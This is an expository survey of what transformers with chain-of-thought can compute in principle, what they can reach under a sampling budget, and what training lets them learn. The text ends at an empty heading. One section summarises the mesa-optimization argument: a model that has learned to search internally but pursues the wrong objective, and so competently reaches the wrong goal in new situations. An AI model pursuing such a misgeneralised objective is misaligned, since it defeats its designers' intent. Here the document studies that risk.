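# Expressive power and practical reachability of hypotheses in chain-of-thought reasoning

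## The two claims and the terms they need

People often confuse two properties of language models, expressive power and reachability, when they discuss what a model can come up with. Expressive power is what a neural network of a given design could compute if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, had suitable values. Reachability is what a particular trained network will output when run with a limited amount of computation. Researchers have proved strong theorems about expressive power. For example, a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, can imitate any computer program if it may write unlimited intermediate notes. These theorems don't establish whether a given model will find a given idea with a given amount of computation.

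### Language models, chains of thought and hypotheses

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, write the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as a product over its H tokens:

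π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

A response can therefore be extremely improbable even though no single token in it is.

A chain of thought, or scratchpad, consists of tokens that the model writes and then reads back before it answers. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), defines it as repeatedly applying the same function to all the text so far and appending the output. The weights stay fixed and only the text grows. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) adds one marker for the end of the reasoning and another for the end of the answer, and treats a trace that never reaches the second marker as a computation that never halts. The definition has to cover this case because a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer,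 may run forever on some inputs.

A hypothesis is a candidate rule, program or explanation for some data. *A2RBench* (2026), a method for generating reasoning tests, formalizes this idea. Given example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the hidden rule is a function r with yᵢ = r(xᵢ) for every pair, and a language model writes r as executable Python code. Usually many rules fit the same examples. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tests models with a guessing game, and in one game the opening examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The hidden rule was "artifact", meaning any man-made object. Early on, the model guessed electrical components with coils or windings, which also fits all three examples.

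The learned prior is the set of probabilities that a trained model gives to hypotheses before any search begins. Because one hypothesis can have many wordings, its prior probability is the sum of π(y | x) over all the responses y that express it. This sum depends on both the prompt and the weights. A model's average prediction error is a poor guide to the prior probability of any one rare hypothesis. Chen and colleagues show that average error can fall while the model gets worse at Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best. They prove that coverage, meaning enough probability on responses that are rare and good, is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed.

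### The claims with their quantifiers

The claim about expressive power runs as follows. For every computable hypothesis h, there exist weights θ such that, for every input x, the model M with those weights computes h(x):

∀h ∃θ ∀x: M_θ(x) = h(x)

The weights come after the hypothesis in this claim, so a proof may choose new weights for each h. For example, *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) shows that one artificial neuron, applied repeatedly to its own output, can simulate any feedforward circuit of size s in a number of steps that grows as s². All circuits of that size share one way of encoding the input, but the neuron's weights depend on the circuit. The proof builds them from the circuit's own weights, so anyone who wants to use this construction to compute a particular function must already have a circuit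 for it.

A single θ can serve every h, despite the order of the quantifiers, if the weights imitate a universal machine, a program that runs any other program. This works only when the prompt already contains h written out as a program, so someone must have found h beforehand.

Reachability has no free choice of weights. These trained weights θ, with this prompt x, this search method S and this budget B, output the hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ:

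Pr[ S(θ, x, B) outputs h ] ≥ 1 − δ

The budget may count samples, tokens, time or money, and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. A reachability claim needs to specify both the budget and the search method. The last step of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so unrestricted sampling with no limit on attempts would eventually produce every hypothesis that fits in a response. Calling a hypothesis reachable without stating a budget therefore conveys almost no information.

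The search method matters because many systems do not sample from the full distribution. Under top-p sampling, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. *Lost in Sampling* (2026) reports tests of which words models could produce across ten contexts. Even at p = 0.95, most of the models had a significant fraction of words that the sampler could never select in any of the contexts, although the weights gave those words some probability. A claim about what a model can output therefore needs to specify the sampler.

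### Learnability lies between them

Learnability concerns whether training on finite data leads to weights that compute the target. Magen and colleagues define it for models that write a chain of thought. The learning rule receives m training examples, each consisting of an input and the complete chain of thought that an unknown target produces for it. The rule succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, it returns a predictor whose final answer is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution. Efficient learning also requires that the number of examples and the running time grow at most polynomially in the problem size, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Here δ mainly allows for an unlucky draw of training data, whereas in the definition of reachability it allows for an unlucky search.

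Even for a single neuron, a function can be expressible but hard to learn. A neuron with threshold activation, which outputs only 0 or 1, can be learned efficiently from complete chains of thought. Learning it from final answers alone is hard, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography rests). Suitable weights exist in both cases. Kraus and colleagues make the same distinction for transformers, noting that the earlier proofs establish that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, but do not settle whether a model can learn the simulation from finitely many traces.

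Learnability requires expressive power, because training cannot find weights that compute a target if no such weights exist. Learnability is much less closely tied to reachability. A model may learn several operations perfectly yet almost never combine them in the order a new problem needs. It may also write a program that it could not reliably run by itself. The hypothesis is then reachable as text, even though training never taught the model to compute it.

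The literature does not use these words consistently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines reachability as the highest expected performance that further training could attain from a given starting point within a training budget. Such training changes the model's weights, whereas reachability as defined above holds them fixed. In the paper's experiment, two checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of the open language model OLMo both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, the best runs scored 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

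*BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the distinction needed here. Its method searches for good outputs by steering the internal activity of a frozen language model, and the paper splits any attempt's shortfall into a representational gap and a search gap. The representational gap is the difference between the best possible score and the best expected score anywhere in the space the method searches. The search gap is the difference between that best expected score and the score of the actual attempt. More search can shrink only the search gap. The representational gap depends on both the model's design and its training, so it combines expressive power with learnability, but it is still the right thing to ask about when a search has failed and someone requests more budget.

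### Four things a model may do with a hypothesis

People who say that a model "has" a hypothesis may mean that it can carry out the hypothesis, propose it, recognise it as correct, or keep it for later use. Evidence for one of these abilities is weak evidence for the others.

To carry out a hypothesis is to apply it to a new input and get the right output. The theorems about expressive power concern only this ability. To propose a hypothesis is to write it down as a candidate. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) found that language models were good at proposing rules on most of its datasets when a symbolic interpreter (an ordinary program that executes rules) applied them, but the models struggled to apply their own rules themselves. Those models are old now and the gap may well have changed in size, but the two abilities still need separate tests. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which hides rules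 inside text games, tests them separately. In one test, the model describes the hidden rule in its own words and another language model scores the description from 0 to 2. The other test measures how efficiently the model completes the game's tasks. Two people rescored 99 of the descriptions and agreed with the automatic scorer about as well as they agreed with each other.

Recognising a hypothesis means telling that it is right once it has been stated. In the coil game in *FALSIFYBENCH*, for example, the hidden rule was that the object had to be man-made. The model at one stage tested natural objects to check whether this was required, but it then moved on to living organisms, syllable counts and sound patterns, and it lost. Often an external verifier, such as a software test suite or a proof checker, does the recognising. Verifiers also have limits. *A2RBench* notes that running a rule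 as code ensures that the examples agree with the code, but cannot by itself reveal a logical error in the rule.

Keeping a hypothesis means having it available for a later step or task. Within one chain of thought, the hypothesis stays available in the written text, up to the limit on how much text the model can read at once. The session doesn't change the model's weights, so the hypothesis is lost when the session ends unless someone stores the text or trains the model on it.

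### A rule made of four operations

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. In a puzzle, a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another by applying four operations in order: double every number, reverse the list, replace it with its running totals, and keep every second entry. The list 1, 4, 2, 5 becomes 2, 8, 4, 10, then 10, 4, 8, 2, then 10, 14, 22, 24, and finally 14, 24. The model receives a few pairs of starting and finished lists, without the steps in between, and has to name the four operations.

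Suppose that the model can carry out every one of these operations without error, and that a verifier will recognise the right rule. Suppose also that the rule has only one wording. At each of the four places, given that the operations before it are right, the model gives the correct operation a probability of 1/1,024, or 2^-10. It would do so if it saw 1,024 operations as equally likely. The probability of the whole rule is then

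2^-10 × 2^-10 × 2^-10 × 2^-10 = 2^-40

or about one in 1.1 trillion.

These numbers are stipulated to make the example extreme and do not come from any measured model. The rule is clearly within the model's expressive power, since a four-line program computes it. Learnability is no obstacle either, because the model already carries out each part and could follow the complete rule if told it. All the remaining uncertainty is in the learned prior, the search method and the budget.

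### Why alignment theorists care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. One of its central arguments concerns models that search while they run. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer in this sense. The network it produces may also be one, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

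Their reason for expecting such networks starts from the variety of situations a model may meet. Training can tune fixed responses to the situations it covers, and can correct the model's behaviour elsewhere only after the fact. A model that searches can work out a good action for a new situation on the spot. They put this into a toy model. Training has P bits of selection to spend, where one bit cuts a space of possibilities in half, and there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a search worth x bits per situation costs f(x), and the rest of the effort divides among the situations, so that each receives

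(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and a 20-bit search uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, and tuning plus search gives it 70. With 100 kinds, tuning alone gives each one 10 bits, and tuning plus search gives it 25. Adding learned search therefore becomes the better option as the variety of situations grows. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model makes questionable simplifications.

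Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues list further conditions that affect whether a system learns to search. Pressure towards short descriptions favours learned search, because a general procedure for solving mazes takes less space to describe than the turns of one long maze. The ability to store intermediate results also favours it, and a chain of thought now gives language models a form of this ability. Penalties on running time and restriction to a narrow task work against it. Training must also be able to find the search procedure through small improvements. They call this condition reachability, and it belongs under learnability in the terms used above. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a version of their work for an online forum, uses "algorithmic range" for roughly what is called expressive power here.

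Hubinger and colleagues worry about a capable search with the wrong objective. An agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red may have learned to reach red things instead. In a maze with blue doors, it would then navigate competently to the wrong place. How serious this is for a given model depends partly on how far its search extends in untested situations. Hubinger and colleagues note in a footnote that x must have some maximum, because a model has limited computing power when it runs. In their units, the four-operation rule lies 40 bits deep in the learned prior, and a proof of expressive power doesn't show whether any particular model's search goes that deep.

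## How a transformer with a scratchpad can run any program

Most proofs that a transformer can compute anything computable show that it can imitate a Turing machine, the model of a computer that Alan Turing published in 1936. The machine has a tape as long as the computation needs, divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. For every combination of current state and symbol under the head, a finite table of rules gives a new state, a symbol to write, and a move for the head. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, Turing machines can carry out every mechanical procedure. A transformer design that can imitate all of them can therefore compute whatever a computer can.

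### One token for each step

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) illustrates the imitation with a machine that replaces *ab* with *cb*, running on the input *aab*. One such machine starts in the state "scan", with its head over the first cell. When it reads an *a*, it enters the state "seen-a" and moves right. If the next symbol is a *b*, it enters "back" and moves left, then overwrites the *a* with a *c* and halts. For each step, the transformer writes one token that records the new state, the written symbol and the head's move.

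| Step | State and symbol read | Token: new state, symbol written, move | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scan, *a* in cell 1 | seen-a, *a*, right | *aab* |
| 2 | seen-a, *a* in cell 2 | seen-a, *a*, right | *aab* |
| 3 | seen-a, *b* in cell 3 | back, *b*, left | *aab* |
| 4 | back, *a* in cell 2 | halt, *c*, stay | *acb* |

Only the third column appears in the chain of thought, so the transformer has to compute everything else from the input and the tokens so far. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that it can do this for any Turing machine, using one token per step of the machine and then one per symbol of the answer.

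Before writing the fourth token, the transformer must compute which cell the head is over. The moves so far are right, right and left, so the head is one cell to the right of where it started, over cell 2. Attention combines information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages. Averaging the moves gives their sum divided by the number of tokens, which changes at every step. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the effect of this changing divisor with a method they call a layer-norm hash. If x is the position and i is the number of tokens so far, the network computes x/i and 1/i and rescales the pair to a fixed length. The result depends only on x, because (x/i, 1/i) points in the same direction as (x, 1) for every i. For cell 2, the pair is (2/5, 1/5) at the fifth token and (2/8, 1/8) at the eighth, and both rescale to the same vector.

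The transformer can now look up the cell's contents using attention, which compares the vector for the current position with the vectors stored at earlier steps and selects the latest step that wrote to the same cell. Here, that is step 2, which wrote an *a*. A cell that no step has written to still holds its input symbol. The transformer then applies the rule for "back" and *a*. The table of rules is finite, so a network of fixed size can store it. If the machine kept running and returned to cell 2, the lookup would find two steps that wrote there and would have to return the *c* from step 4, so the construction needs a way to prefer the most recent match.

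Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic had proved a similar result in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021) for an older design in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this proof left out layer normalization, the rescaling step in real transformers, and gave the network each token's position i as a raw number. Layer normalization prevents a network from representing numbers that grow without limit, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to current models.

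### What a transformer can do without a scratchpad

A transformer that answers immediately uses a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. Researchers therefore compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The relevant circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, together with majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth (the longest path from input to output) and size that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.

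Merrill and Sabharwal showed earlier that every problem a standard transformer can solve without a scratchpad lies in TC⁰, if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Several problems that need many dependent steps probably lie outside this class, though this rests on conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. These problems include following an arbitrary finite automaton (a machine with states but no tape to write on), deciding whether a directed graph has a path between two points, and solving systems of linear equations.

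TC⁰ still contains some demanding problems, such as multiplying two long numbers. It also contains parity, the problem of determining whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even or odd. But a problem in TC⁰ can be hard for actual transformers. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some formal models of transformers can express parity without a scratchpad, while trained transformers consistently struggle with it on long inputs.

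### How much power each length of trace adds

The simulation uses as many tokens as the machine takes steps, so a longer chain of thought allows a longer computation. Let t(n) be the number of tokens allowed for an input of length n, and let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve within that allowance. Merrill and Sabharwal prove three bounds:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

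CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors

TIME and SPACE are the classes of problems that a Turing machine can solve within the given number of steps or tape cells, up to a constant factor. The first bound comes from the simulation described above, and the other two come from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. That machine has to store the tokens written so far and go through all of them to produce each new one, so the total work grows roughly as the square of the length of the sequence.

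A transformer gains little from a logarithmic number of tokens, which is about 20 for an input of a million symbols. The second bound still limits it to problems solvable in logarithmic space, and directed graph connectivity is not one of them if the usual conjectures hold. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem for which so short a trace would help.

A transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise, if the number of scratchpad tokens grows linearly with the input length. It writes down the automaton's state after each input symbol. For parity, the automaton needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". With a linear number of tokens, the transformer cannot recognise languages outside the context-sensitive class, which is much larger than the regular class.

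If the trace may grow as any polynomial in the input length, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those that Turing machines can solve in polynomial time. Both directions follow from the bounds, because a polynomial number of machine steps needs a polynomial number of tokens, and the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Theorists treat P as the class of efficiently solvable problems, but the simulation can still use a very large number of tokens. For directed graph connectivity, the number of tokens grows as n², so a graph described in 10,000 symbols could need on the order of 100 million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical.

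A trace might need fewer tokens than the Turing machine takes steps. A Turing machine takes about N steps to check whether N bits are all 1, because it has to visit every bit, but a transformer can do it without a trace by using one attention head to detect a 0. Amiri and colleagues study when such shortcuts are impossible. They use a simplified model, unique hard attention, in which each attention head reads from exactly one position, and prove that any trace for parity must grow at least linearly with the length of the input.

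The proof starts by fixing some input bits to values that draw the attention heads towards them. Every internal value then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with the input's length. This means each token of the trace can be determined by fixing a limited number of further bits. If the trace were much shorter than the input, this procedure would determine all of it, including the answer, while leaving a large share of the input bits free. For parity this is a contradiction, because flipping any free bit changes the answer.

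The same method shows that a regular language needs no trace in this model if constant-depth circuits without majority gates can recognise it, and a trace of at least linear length otherwise. Multiplication, finding a median and graph reachability also need at least linear traces, and Amiri and colleagues construct traces that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors. They then trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits, giving them only every k-th step of the full trace. The models succeeded when k was about 3 or less, which fits the theorem because it allows a trace to be shorter by a constant factor. The bounds hold only for unique hard attention, so a model that averages over many positions could need a shorter trace.

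### What the proofs assume

Each of these constructions uses weights specific to one machine. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their proofs do not show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively.

The constructions also assume that the transformer can read any amount of text at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta call this a useful abstraction because it lets theorists treat a transformer like an automaton that accepts strings of any length. Real models, however, have a fixed context window, such as 256,000 tokens. With V possible tokens and a window of N, there are only V^N different full windows. A deterministic model that sees only the last N tokens must therefore eventually halt or repeat a window, and once it repeats one, it loops forever. The assumption of unlimited context is less damaging than it may look, because physical computers also have finite memory and people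 still usefully describe them as universal. But the theorem alone does not cover a computation that outgrows the window.

The assumption about numerical precision is more awkward. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the trace, because the network has to distinguish more positions as the text gets longer. The construction also assumes an idealised form of attention that puts equal weight on the best-matching positions and none on the others. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, and they round their internal values to 16 or even 8 bits.

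Brösamle and Eckstein remove the last two assumptions by making the network bigger. They first build a transformer that uses idealised attention and has only −1, 0 and 1 as internal values, then convert it to softmax attention. Because these values are far apart, an extra layer can push a slightly wrong value back to the nearest one, so rounding errors do not accumulate. The transformer stores positions as r-bit binary numbers and writes the head's position into the trace after every r steps. It finds the latest write to a cell with a binary search that takes r layers.

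The size of the network now depends on the longest computation it must handle. For a limit of T steps, depth and width grow in proportion to log T, and the number of parameters grows as (log T)³. With r = 20, for example, the trace and the tape must stay within about a million positions, and doubling this limit takes one more bit. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format suffices for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also show that the earlier constructions can fail at short context lengths, even with 32-bit rounding. The drawback of the new construction is that no single network can handle computations of every length.

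Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether size or precision matters more in practice by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku puzzles. Models with six layers performed poorly on the longest traces, of around 16,000 tokens. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit values made almost no difference, whereas adding two layers fixed the problem. This is one task with small models, but it is evidence for a theory in which the network's size grows rather than its precision. They also analyse models that periodically replace their trace with a summary of the machine's current state, head positions and tape. The network's size and the context it needs then depend on how much tape the machine uses, not on how long it runs, so long computations that need little memory can use a much smaller network and context.

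### Language models produce distributions

Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, object that comparisons between language models and Turing machines usually involve a category error. In the standard theory, a Turing machine decides whether a string belongs to a set, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to strings. A proof about yes-or-no decisions therefore doesn't establish which probability distributions a language model can represent. The outputs also differ, because the transformer in the proof by Pérez and his co-authors outputs tokens that describe the machine's changes of state, and these don't appear in the machine's own output.

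Their repair replaces the ordinary Turing machine with a probabilistic one, which chooses each step at random according to fixed weights and so produces a distribution over output strings. They then treat the extra tokens as a chain of thought that a very simple program, with a finite number of states and no other memory, deletes afterwards. Many traces may leave the same final string y once this program, written φ, has removed the working. The probability of y is the sum over all of them:

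p(y) = Σ p(x), over all traces x with φ(x) = y

The learned prior of a hypothesis is a sum of the same kind. With these definitions, Nowak and colleagues prove that transformers with a chain of thought can represent every distribution that a probabilistic Turing machine can produce. They also prove the converse for transformers that compute with rational numbers. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never halt.

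The repair also shows a benefit of the scratchpad that is absent from the yes-or-no theory. A machine may make a hidden random choice that affects all its later output but doesn't show in its next symbol. A model that writes only the output may be unable to recover that choice, whereas a model with a scratchpad can write it down and read it back. Nowak and colleagues show that simple recurrent networks with fixed precision can represent every distribution that a probabilistic finite automaton can produce if they use a chain of thought. Without one, they can represent only the distributions of the deterministic automata, which are a strictly smaller class.

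The universality result still relies on the unrealistic assumption that precision grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof also replaces the usual softmax with an output function that can give a token a probability of exactly zero. According to the paper, the results extend to softmax if the network may use infinite values. An ordinary model with finite values gives every wrong step some small probability, so a sampled trace can always go wrong.

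### Fixed weights and a program in the prompt

The theorems described so far allow different weights for every machine. People use language models differently, giving one set of weights many different prompts. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that a single finite transformer is enough if the program is in the prompt. In the notation used earlier, with p for the prompt, their claim is:

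∃θ ∀h ∃p ∀x: M_θ(p, x) = h(x)

A single set of weights must now work for every computable h. The prompt can depend on h, but it must work for every input x.

They designed a small programming language for these prompts. A program operates on two tapes, A and B, whose cells each hold 0 or 1. It can move either head one cell, write a 0 or a 1, halt, or jump to another instruction if the current cell of a chosen tape holds a given bit. A jump can be any distance, and a finite vocabulary cannot have a separate token for each one, so the prompt spells the distance out. A jump four instructions forward contains four plus signs. The language uses 23 tokens, including those the transformer writes in its trace.

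This generality adds little overhead. The transformer needs at most about t log t tokens to run a computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine with any number of tapes, and a number proportional to t if the machine has two tapes. Qiu and colleagues also rule out some trivial explanations for the theorem. A finite transformer cannot have memorised infinitely many functions, nor can a finite prompt list the answers when there are infinitely many possible inputs. However, they construct the weights in the proof rather than learning them through training.

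Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, show something similar for a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They use a Lag system, a model of computation that treats memory as a queue. At each step, the system reads the first few symbols of a string, adds one or more symbols at the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. The researchers translated a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each of which reads two symbols. They developed one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a model's input) with which Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

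A finite test can prove a claim about infinitely many computations because every step of every computation uses one of these rules. If the model gets each rule right and always gives the same output for the same input, it can never make a mistake. To make its output repeatable, the researchers always took the most probable token and fixed any other source of randomness. Ordinary sampling would break the guarantee. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, a run of 10,000 steps would be entirely correct only about 37% of the time.

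The language model's share of the computation is open to dispute. Schuurmans and colleagues describe the computation as unaided, in contrast to earlier work by Schuurmans in which outside programs parsed the model's output and managed its memory. But their method still needs a non-standard way of generating text. A simple loop gives the model two symbols from the front of a string, appends its output to the end, and moves forward by one symbol. The loop also maintains the string, which can grow without limit. The model only applies a fixed table of 2,027 entries. This is enough for formal universality, because a Turing machine's control is also a finite table, but it is weak evidence about the model's ability to solve problems.

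Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, make this point much more sharply with untrained networks. They reduced the Lag system to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols and first used automated trial and error, with feedback about which rules the model got wrong, to find a system prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 applied every rule. They then froze networks with random weights and, in place of a prompt, trained a codebook that translates each symbol into an input for the network and translates the network's outputs back into symbols. Both transformers and recurrent networks applied all 1,857 rules correctly above a certain size, which depended on the design. The codebook translates one symbol at a time, so the random network still had to combine the two symbols in each rule.

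If random networks are universal, universality cannot distinguish a capable model from a useless one. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves what they call programmability, the ease of finding a prompt that produces a desired behaviour. They argue that a language model's failure at a computable task is in principle a failure of prompting, since a suitable prompt must exist. They acknowledge that such a prompt may be long, have little structure and be hard to find, and that computational complexity limits what people can obtain in practice.

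Since a universal transformer can run any program given in its prompt, whether it solves a problem depends on whether someone can write the right prompt. Anyone who has a two-tape Turing machine with K working states can translate it mechanically into 27K + 1 instructions in the language that Qiu and colleagues designed. But someone must first find the machine, just as a user would have to know the hidden rule in the four-operation puzzle before writing it into the prompt.

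A user who didn't know the rule could write a different program, one that tries every sequence of four operations and checks each against the examples. This program is short, and a universal transformer running it would eventually print the right rule. But there are 2⁴⁰ sequences to try, so the trace could exceed a trillion tokens even at one token per sequence. The model might instead write a better program in its chain of thought. Whether it does depends on its learned prior, which the universality proofs do not address.

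## What training teaches a model to compute

Models train on a finite set of examples with some maximum length, whereas most of the constructions in the previous section handle traces of any length. Kraus and colleagues therefore study length generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs or traces longer than those in training. They cite experiments on algorithms, logic, planning and symbolic reasoning in which accuracy fell sharply as problems or chains of thought got longer, and they ask whether theory can explain the drop.

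### An idealized learner and a language for counting

Ordinary training is hard to analyse, so Kraus and colleagues adapt an idealized learner from earlier work. For each length n, this learner sees every correct partial trace up to that length, along with the right next token. It then picks a transformer Tₙ that predicts all these tokens correctly. It may choose only among transformers with finite precision whose treatment of position depends on relative distances and ignores distances beyond some threshold. A penalty on complexity makes it prefer simple ones. Let M be the procedure that generates the correct traces, and let f(n) be the longest length in the test. The learner generalizes if there is some N₀ such that

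Tₙ(p) = M(p) for every n > N₀ and every partial trace p of length at most f(n)

A problem counts as learnable if at least one trace format makes this true, so a researcher may look for the most convenient format.

The learner's success depends on whether C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can do at any length, can express the procedure. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract or compare such counts. A common extension also lets it look back a fixed number of positions. C-RASP has no instruction for finding the most recent position that meets a condition.

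Parity shows how much the format of the trace matters. After each bit, the usual trace records whether the number of 1s so far is even (E) or odd (O), so 1101 gives O, E, E, O. To write the k-th token, the model must find the k-th bit, which a C-RASP program cannot do for arbitrary k. Kraus and colleagues use a trace that starts with E and then adds one alternating token for each 1 in the input. For 1101 this gives E, O, E, O, and the last token is the answer. The program only has to compare the number of tokens written with the number of 1s and look at the previous token.

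### Why a fixed alphabet keeps the learner within TC⁰

Kraus and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no problem a C-RASP program can solve with a chain of thought of any length is in TC⁰, the same class that limits standard transformers without a scratchpad.

The proof relies on a program having a fixed number of counts. Once the model starts writing, the input can affect the trace only through these counts at the last few input positions. Each count is at most the input length N, so c counts have at most (N + 1)^c combinations of values. For three counts and 1,000 symbols, that is about a billion combinations, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible binary inputs. Each combination determines the rest of the trace, including the answer. A TC⁰ circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the answer in a table, without running the chain of thought.

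For a problem outside TC⁰, the idealized learner therefore fails at infinitely many training lengths n for some choice of the test length f(n). The result covers transformers with no position encoding or with a separate code for each absolute position, and Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with two other common schemes, rotary encodings and ALiBi. The result is considerably weaker for covering only some choice of f(n), because a learner that cannot generalize to every length could still generalize to twice the training length.

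This is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem that polynomially long traces let transformers solve every problem in P. Their theorem allows any weights, while this one allows only weights that the idealized learner would settle on and that keep working as the length grows.

### Signposts and records of change

The Turing-machine simulation fails in C-RASP because of two operations, copying a string and retrieving the latest symbol written to a tape cell. A transformer can copy a string by finding where the last few symbols it wrote appear in the original and reading off the next one, but in a string with repetitions those symbols may appear in many places.

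Kraus and colleagues get round the copying problem with signposts, which are tokens that give every cell a unique name. The input *aab* becomes *a* 1 *a* 2 *b* 3, and the trace refers to cells by these names. To get round the retrieval problem, the trace records changes instead of values. For each step it writes four tokens: the state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator, and either "keep" or a change such as *a*→*c*. For any symbol s, the program can then compute a balance for the current cell:

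B(s) = (1 if the cell started with s, otherwise 0) + changes into s − changes out of s

Only the symbol currently in the cell has a balance of 1. In the earlier example, the machine replaced the *a* in cell 2 with a *c*. If the head returned to that cell, the balance of *a* would be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and that of *c* would be 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The order of the changes doesn't affect the balances, so the model never has to find the latest change.

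With an unlimited supply of signposts, this format works for every Turing machine, and the idealized learner generalizes to any test length. The trace grows only in proportion to the number of machine steps plus the input length. Changing the position encoding can also get past the barrier. Kraus and colleagues credit Jiang and co-authors with the first length-generalizing construction that is Turing-complete, but that construction uses custom relative encodings that nobody had yet used to train a language model.

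### How far the idealized learner predicts real training

Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers with 25 million parameters on three tasks: computing parity, evaluating Boolean formulas (made of AND, OR and NOT), and tracking five objects through a series of swaps. Theorists believe the last two lie outside TC⁰. The team trained the models on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on problems of length up to 60.

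On parity, models with the change-based trace generalized robustly to twice the training length, while those with the usual trace failed. Signposts markedly improved generalization on Boolean formulas. On the swaps task, models with signposts alone generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding records of change improved the results further. In a simpler version of the task with two kinds of object, signposts substantially reduced copying errors, and records of change kept state-update errors rare. These results are good evidence that the theory identifies the right obstacles.

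The results are weaker evidence about what training usually finds. Kraus and colleagues report the three best runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on problems longer than those in training. When they raised the training length to 50, only one run generalized on the swaps task, and they suspect this was due to too little training. The swaps task also required giving extra weight to the most important tokens during training. Part of the gain on Boolean formulas may come from the annotation itself, since the signposts mark which parts of the formula to combine and in what order.

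They also tried signposts in prompts for three existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ordinary numbers as the markers. Five worked examples in this format generally improved accuracy on Boolean formulas and swaps, especially on longer problems. Without signposts, some models did worse than random guessing on long problems because they failed to follow the instructions, so part of the improvement may have come from models following the instructions better.

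The idealized learner fits every short trace perfectly, whereas real training usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps on a sample of traces. The theorems also give no value for N₀, so they cannot be used to predict whether a particular model has trained on long enough problems. The assumption of unlimited signposts matters less, because a model with a context window of N tokens needs only about N/2 of them. Many real problems have no obvious tape whose changes a model could record, which is a bigger practical difficulty.

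### Theorems in which learning succeeds

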